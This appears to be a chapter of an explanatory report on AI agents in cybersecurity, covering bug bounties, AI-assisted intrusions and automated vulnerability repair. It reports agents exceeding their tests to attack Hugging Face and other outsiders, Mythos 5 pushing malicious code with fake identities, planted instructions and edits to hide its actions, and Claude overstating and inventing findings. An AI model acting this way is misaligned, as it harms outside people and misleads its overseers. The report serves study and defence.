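| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| **Fixed** | 130 |
| **Accepted, mostly without a fix** | 303 |
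| **New or awaiting a decision** | 158 |
| **Duplicate of an earlier report** | 208 |
| **Informative** | 209 |
| **Not applicable** | 36 |

XBOW's own figures contradict its claim, in the same account, that programme owners had confirmed every submission as a real, actionable issue. Owners had accepted 433 of the 886 reports they had ruled on, or 49%. The share rises to 72% if duplicates are included, since these usually describe real flaws that somebody else reported first. Many of the "informative" reports came from programmes whose rules excluded that kind of flaw, so they were not necessarily false either.

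HackerOne's leaderboard awards points for the number and complexity of flaws reported. CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* reports that XBOW averaged about 17 on a 1-to-50 impact scale. Programme owners had rated 54 of its recent findings critical and 242 high, but two-thirds were medium or low. A person who reported a few critical flaws could have been more useful to a client and still ranked lower.

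People reviewed the reports and helped choose the targets, and engineers adjusted the system when a task took more than 100 attempts. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, told CyberScoop that between 0% and 10% of findings were false, depending on the type of flaw. The company's account of its rise omits the number of findings that reviewers discarded, so the leaderboard shows how well the system and its staff did together.

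XBOW's system also cost more to run than it earned in bounties. Wiz's low costs per success are compatible with this. Suppose a run costs $2, succeeds half the time when there is a flaw to find, and only one site in a thousand has such a flaw. Each success then takes about 2,000 runs and costs $4,000. Two of the seven bounties Wiz lists for the flaws its agents found were smaller than that.

HackerOne later separated companies from individuals in its rankings. XBOW stopped trying to climb them in August 2025 and turned to testing customers' software before release. The bounty companies have started to sell agents too. Bugcrowd launched one, Savant Pathseeker, in July 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Bugcrowd launches Savant Pathseeker for continuous agentic pentesting*, 2026).

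Agents have not ended paid bug hunting so far. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), Kara Sprague said that payouts to researchers were 26% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Many of those researchers use AI, so the increase does not show that people hunt better without it. Sprague expects routine findings to earn less and thinks people have an advantage in finding flaws that depend on how a business works, such as a refund process that someone can abuse.

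Sprague also argues that a varied crowd finds more than many copies of similar models do. HackerOne's business depends on that crowd, but the university study supports part of her argument. The ten professionals found 49 different flaws between them, but nobody found more than 13. Most flaws appeared in only one or two people's reports.

### False reports and automatic checks

Anyone can now get a chatbot to write a convincing vulnerability report and then submit it. The recipient has to set up the right version of the software and try to reproduce the problem. If a programme receives 1,000 reports, each takes half an hour to check and 50 are valid, its staff spend ten hours checking reports for every valid one.

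In October 2026 Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty programme. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) attributes the pause to a surge of invalid AI-generated reports that overwhelmed the reviewers. Google had already warned in March about reports of invented or trivial flaws, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (Keverenge, 2026). A pause also keeps out valid reports, so some real flaws may have stayed unreported.

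Newer tools try to check their findings before a person sees them. The easiest method is to ask a second model, but it may repeat the first model's mistake. According to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW argues for checks that do not rely on a language model. For example, an ordinary program could have caught ARTEMIS's false login by requesting a page that only a logged-in administrator can open.

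Such checks work best for flaws with an unmistakable effect. Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, told CyberScoop that the flaws AI tools find vary widely in impact but are relatively easy to test for and confirm with a program. A tool that reports only what it can confirm will raise fewer false alarms, but it may also discard real flaws, such as the ferry company's reusable ticket if the company didn't intend to allow reuse.

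## Intrusions carried out by AI agents

AI agents have attacked organisations without their permission. In some cases, people ordered the attack and used AI to carry it out. In others, a developer or evaluator gave an agent a hacking test, and the agent attacked organisations outside the test while trying to pass it, though nobody had ordered it to.

When someone orders an AI agent to carry out an attack, the model's maker can sometimes stop it by refusing the requests or closing the attacker's account. Neither measure helps when the agent attacks during an authorised test with its safeguards switched off.

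| | Who chose the target | What the AI did | What people did | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Espionage campaign, September 2025** | Human operators | Most steps, from mapping networks to sorting stolen data | Approved the main escalations | A handful of break-ins, with data stolen |
| **Binance theft, June to October 2026** | Human attackers | Helped the attackers reach two more computers | Apparently everything else | $6.3 billion stolen |
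| **Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026** | The agents | The whole intrusion | Set a test that had nothing to do with the victim | Internal data and credentials exposed |
| **AISI test, July 2026** | The agents | Submitted malicious code and invented people to support it | Set the test; a maintainer refused the code | None found |

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group's roughly 30 targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It spent ten days working out the extent of the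 campaign, closing accounts and notifying victims as it went.

The operators chose the targets. Their software then divided each attack into small jobs for separate instances of Claude, so that each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also pretended to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences.

Claude mapped the networks, looked for vulnerabilities and wrote exploits. Once inside, it collected passwords, worked out which systems they opened, and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. It mostly used ordinary open-source penetration testing tools. It also kept records, so the operators could resume a campaign days later without reconstructing what had happened. Anthropic believes the group then passed its access to other teams.

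People made the decisions at three main points:

- whether to go from reconnaissance to exploitation
- whether to use stolen passwords to move through the network
- which data to take and keep

This puts the campaign between levels 2 and 3 on the scale of autonomy described earlier, because people approved whole phases of the attack but not each command.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and analysing a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes on the review. People therefore accounted for at most about 14% of the time in either example, but they made the most important decisions. The examples also leave out the work of building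 the software that directed Claude.

Anthropic based its estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests. At its peak, the system made several requests per second, which Anthropic regards as proof of an autonomous model. A person could not type requests that fast, but a simple program could send prepared ones at the same rate, so the speed is evidence of automation rather than autonomy under Mayoral-Vilches's distinction. Anthropic's description of how Claude adapted to what it found on each network is better evidence of autonomy, but the company did not publish the logs supporting this description.

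Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported obtaining passwords that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

All the public evidence for this account comes from Anthropic. The company did not name the victims or say how many intrusions it meant by "a handful". It left out the technical traces, such as the attackers' network addresses, that would let other organisations search their own systems for the same group. It also did not explain why it blamed the Chinese state. Outsiders therefore cannot check the attribution or reproduce the figure of 80% to 90%.

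Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it recommends AI for defence at the end of the report. But it was in the best position to see what Claude did, and it would have had little reason to mention the invented results if it were only trying to advertise its model. The general account is credible, but the percentage is a rough estimate.

### The Binance theft

GTG-1002 supplied its own AI, whereas the people who robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Binance used an AI tool that belonged to the exchange. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's account of the five-month operation.

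1. **June.** An engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance discovered the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers had learned what the engineer did and who the engineer's colleagues were.
2. **September.** Somebody posing as a project director contacted a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
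3. **20 October.** The attackers used this engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of the systems of two wallet developers.
4. **29 October.** Using stolen credentials, they ran a malicious program against the service that approves transfers from Binance's wallets. Within four minutes they had taken 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP. They then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies.

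The total loss was about $6.3 billion. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, and Binance promised to cover its customers' losses. The FBI blames a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, but North Korea denies this.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was the attackers' use of the victim's AI. None of the other steps required an AI model. Constantin (2026) reports in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. AI could have helped with the fake interviews, but people have long been able to run such a deception without it.

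Neither Segal nor Constantin explains what the internal tool did. It may have carried out a series of actions or only shown the attackers who had access to which computer, so the theft is weak evidence about autonomous attacks. It better illustrates the risk of the AI tools that companies give their staff, because an intruder who takes over an employee's computer may be able to use them too.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

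Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that other people upload. In July 2026 it found that an AI agent system had broken into its production systems.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes the attack. The agents first used a malicious dataset to run code on a machine that processed uploads. They then gained wider control of that machine, collected credentials and moved into several internal server clusters over a weekend.

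The agents reached a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets, and verified that the software it distributes was clean. It was still checking whether the agents had reached any customer or partner data.

The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face's first disclosure mentioned more than 17,000 recorded events, and its later technical report counted about 17,600 actions, an average of only two or three per minute. Most of the actions failed, but the agents could quickly replace a failed approach and kept trying until one worked.

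Hugging Face did not know at first whose agents had carried out the attack. It could tell that the attack was autonomous and that the harness resembled one used for security research. It suggested that the model might be a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed, or an open-weight one without restrictions.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, were responsible for the intrusion. The models had left the test environment while taking the ExploitGym test and were looking for its answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

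OpenAI later said that its models had broken into four accounts on four publicly available services. They had also used a customer's unsecured system on the cloud platform Modal as a base for the main attack. OpenAI had found nothing else as serious as the break-in at Hugging Face.

The change in attribution shows how little a victim may be able to learn from its own records. Hugging Face correctly identified the types of attacker and harness, but could not tell that the attack had started as a test at another AI company. Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI realised only after Hugging Face's disclosure that its models were responsible.

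OpenAI explained that the models were trying to solve the test and had no malicious intent. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical report, noted that the agents had run every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. These accounts do not establish Forlini's conclusion that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". An agent might simulate a command to avoid damage or to find out whether it would work, and in either case it could still recognise that the system belonged to somebody else.

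The evidence for this intrusion is much stronger than for GTG-1002. The victim had its own records and published a 23-page account, and OpenAI, which ran the agents, confirmed its role. OpenAI's own account was less complete. By 29 July it had added only seven bullet points to its original statement, although it promised to publish more after an internal review.

The case is also hard to place on the scale of autonomy. OpenAI had assigned its agents a test, which would make the case level 4 at most, but the agents chose a new target themselves, as a level 5 system would.

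### Anthropic's earlier test incidents

Anthropic then found similar cases in its own tests. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had given Claude access to the real internet.

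These agents had more reason than OpenAI's to think that their targets were part of the exercise. They had received false information about where they were, so the people who set up the tests are partly responsible.

The earliest known case dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not find it until August because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of tests with internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and this review found all four known incidents but no others as serious. This is fairly reassuring about Anthropic's own records, although the search could still have missed an incident that looks different from those four.

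### Mythos 5 and the open-source project

The agents in AISI's July test could reach outsiders from within their test environment, whereas OpenAI's models had to leave theirs. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the underlying models' cyber safeguards.

According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, 122 times in total. In ten of these runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

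Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in one of 35 (3%). These rates are hard to generalise because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had created.

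In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. This is a supply-chain attack, which targets software to reach its users. The agent researched the project's maintainers, submitted the code and created several fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. It also planted instructions meant to mislead AI coding assistants. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

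The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public was also suspicious of it and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. The institute has found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that several attempts nearly succeeded and that human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier stopped them.

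Nobody had told the agent to deceive people or specifically forbidden it to do so. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its scope. This may have encouraged it to look for other targets, but it cannot be the full explanation, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

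### The replays

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", which suggests it might have thought they were part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation at AISI by replaying the incident without internet access. An AI system invented a realistic response to each of the agent's actions, so the agent could not affect real people.

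The replays started just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. The researchers gave it a summary of its earlier work, as harnesses do in long tasks. To this summary they added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the agent continue for up to 50 turns. In separate runs, they asked it whether the attack would be harmful or out of scope.

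With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 edits. If its answers reflect what it would have concluded during the task, a mistaken belief that the maintainer was simulated cannot fully explain its behaviour.

The researchers then added an instruction to the summary telling the agent not to attack. Attacks fell from 100% of runs to 12% (3 of 25). The remaining attacks are worrying, but the instruction was far more effective than the evidence. A clear prohibition in the original test might have prevented much of the harmful behaviour. The replays cannot confirm this, because they began after the agent had prepared its attack, and because such a rule would normally come from the user or the system's instructions, not from a summary.

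Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 gave poor reasons for believing the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but human programmers who use Claude have such files too. The researchers identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real.

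They interpret this as motivated reasoning, meaning the model favoured conclusions that would let it finish its task. Lack of ability is a less likely explanation, since Mythos 5 made these errors more often than less capable Claude models. But the evidence is largely the model's own explanations, which may not accurately describe what caused its actions.

Six of the seven models in this part of the study, including Mythos 5, often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would cause real harm. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, however, they found a clear mismatch between answers and actions in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

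### Other models in simulated tests

The replays all started from one incident, so Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios. Each gave the agent a hacking challenge with a specified target and a summary of its failed attempts. The researchers recorded how often the agent tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the challenge.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
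|---|---|
| **Claude Mythos 5** | 60% |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 32% |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 8% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 7% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 1% |
| **Claude Mythos 5.1** | 0.3% |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 0% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 0% |

These rates apply to agents that have already failed at a difficult task, and would probably be much lower in ordinary use. Some of the low scores are also less reassuring than they look. When GPT-5.5 did not attack, the main reason it gave in its written reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as an account it could not create. It often went ahead in the replays, where the attack was already prepared. Opus 4.8 was also stopped mainly by obstacles, and it often reached its text limit before it could finish.

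GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also difficult to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might behave differently on the real internet. Even so, its targets were outside the scope of its task.

The newer Claude models mostly gave better reasons for holding back, namely that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. But they also suspected much more often that they were being tested, whereas Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from the models recognising the test.

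## Finding and repairing vulnerabilities automatically

Agents can also use their hacking skills to repair software. An agent that finds a flaw and shows how to trigger it has done much of the technical work of fixing it. But the software remains vulnerable until somebody writes a correct patch, its maintainers accept it and users install it.

### The repair pipeline

Take the photo viewer that reserves space for a 100-character title and crashes if the title is longer. Repairing it automatically involves eight steps:

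1. The agent chooses code to examine, starting with the parts that read files from strangers.
2. It forms a suspicion, namely that the function that copies the title never checks its length.
3. It triggers the flaw by making a photo with a 120-character title and opening it in the viewer, which crashes.
4. It removes duplicates. Titles of 130 and 500 characters also crash the viewer, but for the same reason.
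5. It writes a patch that reserves as much space as the title needs.
6. It tests the patch. The prepared photo should no longer cause a crash, and ordinary photos should still open.
7. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the viewer's code, reads the patch and accepts or rejects it.
8. The maintainers release a new version and users install it.

Most research measures the first six steps. The last two depend mainly on people, who now receive reports from agents faster than they can handle them.

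### How fuzzing and language models complement each other

Fuzzing, which Mayhem used in 2016, can trigger flaws without understanding the program. It works best with sanitizers, which are checks that developers build into a test version of the program to stop it as soon as it misuses memory. Without them, a 101-character title stored in a space for 100 might overwrite one unimportant character without anyone noticing.

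Fuzzing is much less effective if the program rejects most inputs. If a file viewer accepts only compressed files, almost any random change makes a file unreadable, and the viewer discards it before reading the title. A language model can read the code, work out the format and write a short script that produces valid files with unusual titles. The fuzzer then tries thousands of variations on these files and records which parts of the program they reach, so the model can identify the check that is stopping the fuzzer and write an input that passes it.

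Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, compared an ordinary fuzzer with the competitors' systems on 63 flaws that the organisers of a DARPA competition had planted in real programs. The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The competitors' systems found 22 of the 29 flaws that the fuzzer missed. Zhang and colleagues mainly credit language models for this, because even a team that had done little to improve its fuzzing found some of these flaws. The models did worse when they had to calculate exactly. The fuzzer and every team missed two flaws that required encrypted or scrambled inputs.

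In November 2024 Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a memory error in SQLite, a widely used database program, before the faulty code reached an official release. The developers fixed the error the day Google reported it to them. Google then fuzzed the code for 150 hours of processor time without finding the error. Big Sleep had started from a recent change to the code and looked for related mistakes, which a fuzzer cannot do.

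### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested automated systems on every step from finding vulnerabilities to writing patches. Unlike the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, it used real open-source software, and the teams did not attack one another.

Seven systems reached the final in 2025 and ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credits. Some tasks covered a whole program, and others covered only a recent change. The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand, so these could not have been in the models' training data.

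A system earned up to 2 points for triggering a flaw and up to 6 for patching it, and late submissions earned only half as much. It also earned points for correctly judging whether another tool's warning was right and for linking its findings about the same flaw. It lost points for wrong links and inaccurate submissions. The organisers tested each patch against the triggering inputs from all seven teams, so a patch that blocked only one of several routes to a flaw could fail.

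According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems in the final analysed more than 54 million lines of code. Together they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. DARPA originally counted 70 planted flaws, so some older accounts give lower percentages for the final.

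The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and DARPA counted 11 patches for them. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws and 12 patches, perhaps because they had more time to examine the submissions.

Team Atlanta, which included researchers from Georgia Tech and Samsung, came first with 392.8 points and won $4 million. The security companies Trail of Bits and Theori came second and third, with 219.4 and 210.7 points, and received $3 million and $1.5 million. Reliability had a large effect on the ranking. The systems from Trail of Bits and Theori both stopped working partway through, and Theori would have come second without its penalty for inaccurate submissions. Another system crashed after producing more than 1,200 inputs that triggered the same flaw. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only basic methods would have placed in the top three if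 it had applied them reliably.

DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the cost at about $152 per successful task. Triggering a flaw or correctly judging a warning also counted as a success, so this figure is not the cost of a repair. Team Atlanta used about $103,000 of its allowance and correctly matched 34 flaws with patches, or about $3,000 each. That is still cheap compared with some bug bounties, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars and usually pay for a report without a patch.

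DARPA and its partner agency ARPA-H required the finalists to release their systems as open-source software and offered another $1.4 million to teams that integrated the technology into important real-world software. Zhang and colleagues warn that adoption will be difficult, because the systems ran on large cloud clusters with budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge. Small projects need something that runs cheaply on one machine. A follow-up project, OSS-CRS, is trying to make the systems easier to use and combine.

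### Patches that pass their tests and are still wrong

Suppose the agent repairs the photo viewer by making it ignore any title longer than 100 characters. The prepared photo no longer causes a crash, and all the test photos open because none of them has a long title. The patch passes both checks, but users can no longer see their long titles. If the agent instead makes the viewer check the length only when it displays a single photo, the slideshow still crashes because it copies titles in the same way.

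Zhang and colleagues found many patches like these when they gave the competition's flaws to two simpler agents, one of them Claude Code. Both agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and received an input that triggered each flaw. Each patched program had to compile, survive the triggering input and pass its existing tests. Human reviewers then rejected 20 of the 53 Claude Code patches that passed these checks (38%) and 26 of the other agent's 57 (46%).

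One patch stopped an image library from crashing but made it produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Others limited how many times a loop could repeat instead of correcting the mistake that made it run forever. Another removed the instruction that released some memory, which created a new fault. The language models cost about $341 for both agents, while checking the patches by hand took two person-weeks.

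The better competition systems checked their patches more before submitting them. Some tried several triggering inputs, had a model criticise the patch or fuzzed the repaired program for a few minutes. About 84% of Team Atlanta's patches and 79% of Trail of Bits' were accurate, compared with 32% of Theori's. Shellphish reached 100%, but Zhang and colleagues think this was partly due to which flaws it patched.

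Google DeepMind's CodeMender, announced in October 2025, checks proposed patches for unintended changes in a program's behaviour and has a model criticise them. People then review the patches before they go to maintainers. Google reported that the system had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in its first six months.

Functional tests also miss security flaws in new code. Haynes (2026), of the security company Endor Labs, reports a test in which agents worked on code that had once needed a security fix, without being told that a vulnerability existed. Claude Fable 5.1's code passed the functional tests in 87.2% of tasks but the security tests in only 37.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.1% and 34.1%. Endor Labs sells tools for finding such flaws, so it benefits from this result, but the gap is very large. Without careful review, agents that write code may add to the flaws that other agents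 have to find.

### CyberGym

Google's fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, has found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in open-source software since 2016. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) turned 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 projects into a benchmark. For each one, an AI agent receives the unpatched code and a description of the flaw, and must produce an input that makes a sanitizer stop the unpatched version but not the patched one.

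At first, the best agents succeeded about 20% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 17.9% without extended reasoning, and GPT-5 reached 22.0% with extended reasoning on a sample of 300 tasks.

The agents also triggered flaws they had not been looking for. In 759 cases their input crashed the patched version, and 35 of these inputs still crashed the latest release. After removing duplicates, Wang and colleagues had nine zero-days, which had been in the software for an average of 969 days. Other crashes led them to 18 patches that had not fully fixed the original flaw, so people also release faulty patches that pass their tests. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search 431 projects without descriptions of any flaws, and the models found another 25 zero-days, for a total of 34.

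Scores have since risen to over 80%. A summary of Anthropic's results, also titled *CyberGym*, gives 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), published in June, gives 81.8% for GPT-5.5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber.

The description makes the task much easier, since it often gives the flaw's approximate location and cause. Without it, GPT-4.1 reproduced only 3.5% of the flaws. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a harder version with 920 vulnerabilities, in which the agent has to find a flaw, trigger it and patch it. The table compares this with a version in which the agent gets the triggering input and only has to write the patch. Each run was limited to 90 minutes and, except in the last row, $10.

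| Model | Patch only | Find, trigger and patch |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4** | 87.1% | 65.9% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 83.0% | 43.8% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 84.1% | 37.9% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit** | 85.8% | 62.6% |

Finding and triggering a flaw was harder than patching it. GPT-5.4 triggered a flaw in 67.9% of tasks and then produced a passing patch almost every time. It did better on flaws it had found itself than on those it was given, probably because the ones it could find were easier.

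An agent could succeed by repairing any flaw in the program, and most did not repair the one the researchers intended. GPT-5.4 fixed the intended flaw in only 22.2% of tasks. Shi and colleagues also found that a small share of patches blocked the crash but left the underlying mistake in place. These patches counted as successes, so the scores somewhat overstate how many flaws the agents fixed. Both benchmarks cover only memory errors in C and C++ programs, and agents may do better or worse on other mistakes, such as the missing invoice check.

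### Codex Security

OpenAI's Codex Security applies the pipeline to its customers' code. It first builds a threat model, which describes what the software does, whom it trusts and where an attacker could reach it. Customers can correct it. The system then looks for flaws, tries to reproduce them in an isolated environment and proposes patches for people to review.

In the 30 days before its public launch in March 2026, OpenAI's Codex Security scanned more than 1.2 million code changes and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. OpenAI wrote that false positives had fallen by more than half during the trial period. By June the system had scanned more than 30 million changes. People had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and an automatic check had marked over 500,000. The automatic count is weaker evidence of repair, because a finding can also disappear when developers delete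 or rewrite the code for other reasons.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the programme's first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

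Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and publishes a running count of what happens to the findings, including those from other Claude models (Anthropic, 2026). The figures on 2 November 2026 were as follows.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| **Found by a Claude model** | 37,966 |
| **Reviewed by outside security firms** | 6,376 |
| **Confirmed by those firms** | 6,009 |
| **Reported to maintainers** | 5,087 |
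| **Acknowledged by maintainers** | 3,635 |
| **Patched** | 629 |

The security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but they concentrated on the more serious ones, so the rate may differ for the rest. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without this outside review, and some of those reports may be false. The other 1,862 reports came from the firms' work, and more than 4,000 other findings that the firms confirmed had not gone to maintainers by that route. Some of these duplicated known flaws, but Anthropic says many others are waiting because nobody has had time to report them.

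Maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws. In May they had patched 6% (97 of 1,596), according to an earlier count quoted in Openwall (2026). Between the two counts, Anthropic sent maintainers about 21 reports a day, and they patched about three a day. The true number of patches is probably somewhat higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) criticised Anthropic for withholding details and pointed out that almost none of the flaws had been patched. Withholding details of an unpatched flaw is reasonable, since attackers could use them. Anthropic's public ledger partly answers the criticism. It includes a code calculated from the details of each listed finding, so outsiders can later check that Anthropic has not changed them. By November, Anthropic had also published specifics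 of many flaws whose disclosure period had ended.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked the ledger on behalf of the security company VulnCheck and found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of them. Anthropic's summary also listed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger listed only 202. The number of confirmed flaws is therefore better evidence of Claude's ability than the number it considers serious, and the count of patches is approximate.

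### AISI's search of its own cloud settings

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's staff spent two weeks using AI models to look for wrong settings in a copy of their research platform that held no real data. They assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's work.

The staff tried three methods. In one, a model only read the source code. In another, an agent explored the running system by itself. In the third, a security researcher directed the model and approved each action.

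Having the model read the source code took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports of serious flaws. However, many of the flaws were less serious than reported, impossible to exploit or already protected against elsewhere. AISI's most experienced engineers had to sort through the reports, so this method took the most human time overall.

The other two methods both revealed a real flaw in how the platform separated its users. An attacker could combine five steps to reach another user's work and data without that person doing anything. One model found the route for less than £150, and using models for the whole project cost less than £1,000. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the flaw, and have since fixed it. Running an attack against a safe copy seems to have been worth the extra preparation, because a working attack needs much less sorting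 than a list of suspected flaws.

### Human review and hurried patches

AISI's engineers could fix their own platform straight away, but many open-source maintainers are volunteers with other work to do. OpenAI cites research from the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used projects it studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of a year's new code. Anthropic says serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers have asked the company to send reports more slowly.

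Companies that own their code can patch it faster because they don't have to persuade an outside maintainer to accept the fix. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, although those flaws may also have been easier to fix.

Sending a patch with the report saves maintainers some work. In Patch the Planet, which OpenAI runs with Trail of Bits, a security engineer spends a week on a project, checks the AI's findings and helps write the fixes. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) gives early results of 64 proposed code changes and 51 public issue reports, and maintainers had already fixed and closed 19 of the issues. By early November, Trail of Bits had reported 2,055 issues in 72 codebases and written patches for 679. Maintainers had accepted 472 of these patches, and the other 207 were still open.

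About 23% of the reported issues had an accepted fix, compared with 12% for Anthropic's reports. The projects had applied for help, so their maintainers may have been unusually willing to act. Even with help, two-thirds of the issues had no patch. One maintainer said that other AI-generated reports usually describe a real bug but misunderstand what the project is meant to protect. Only someone who knows the project can catch that mistake.

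Skipping the review would shorten the queue but could cause other failures. Suppose a ferry company installs an urgent database patch the evening it is released, without the usual week of testing. The patch changes how the database handles dates, and by morning nobody can book a crossing. The company has caused an outage for all its customers to close a flaw that an attacker might never have used.

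In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its software. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. It was meant to help the software detect attacks rather than fix a vulnerability, but a hurried patch could fail in the same way.

### Machine-checked proofs

Tests can only show that a program works on the inputs somebody tried, while a formal proof can cover every input of a stated kind. For the photo viewer, a proof might show that no title of up to 10,000 characters can make the program write outside its reserved memory. A model can write the proof, and a small, separate program then checks each logical step, so people do not need to trust the model or read its whole argument.

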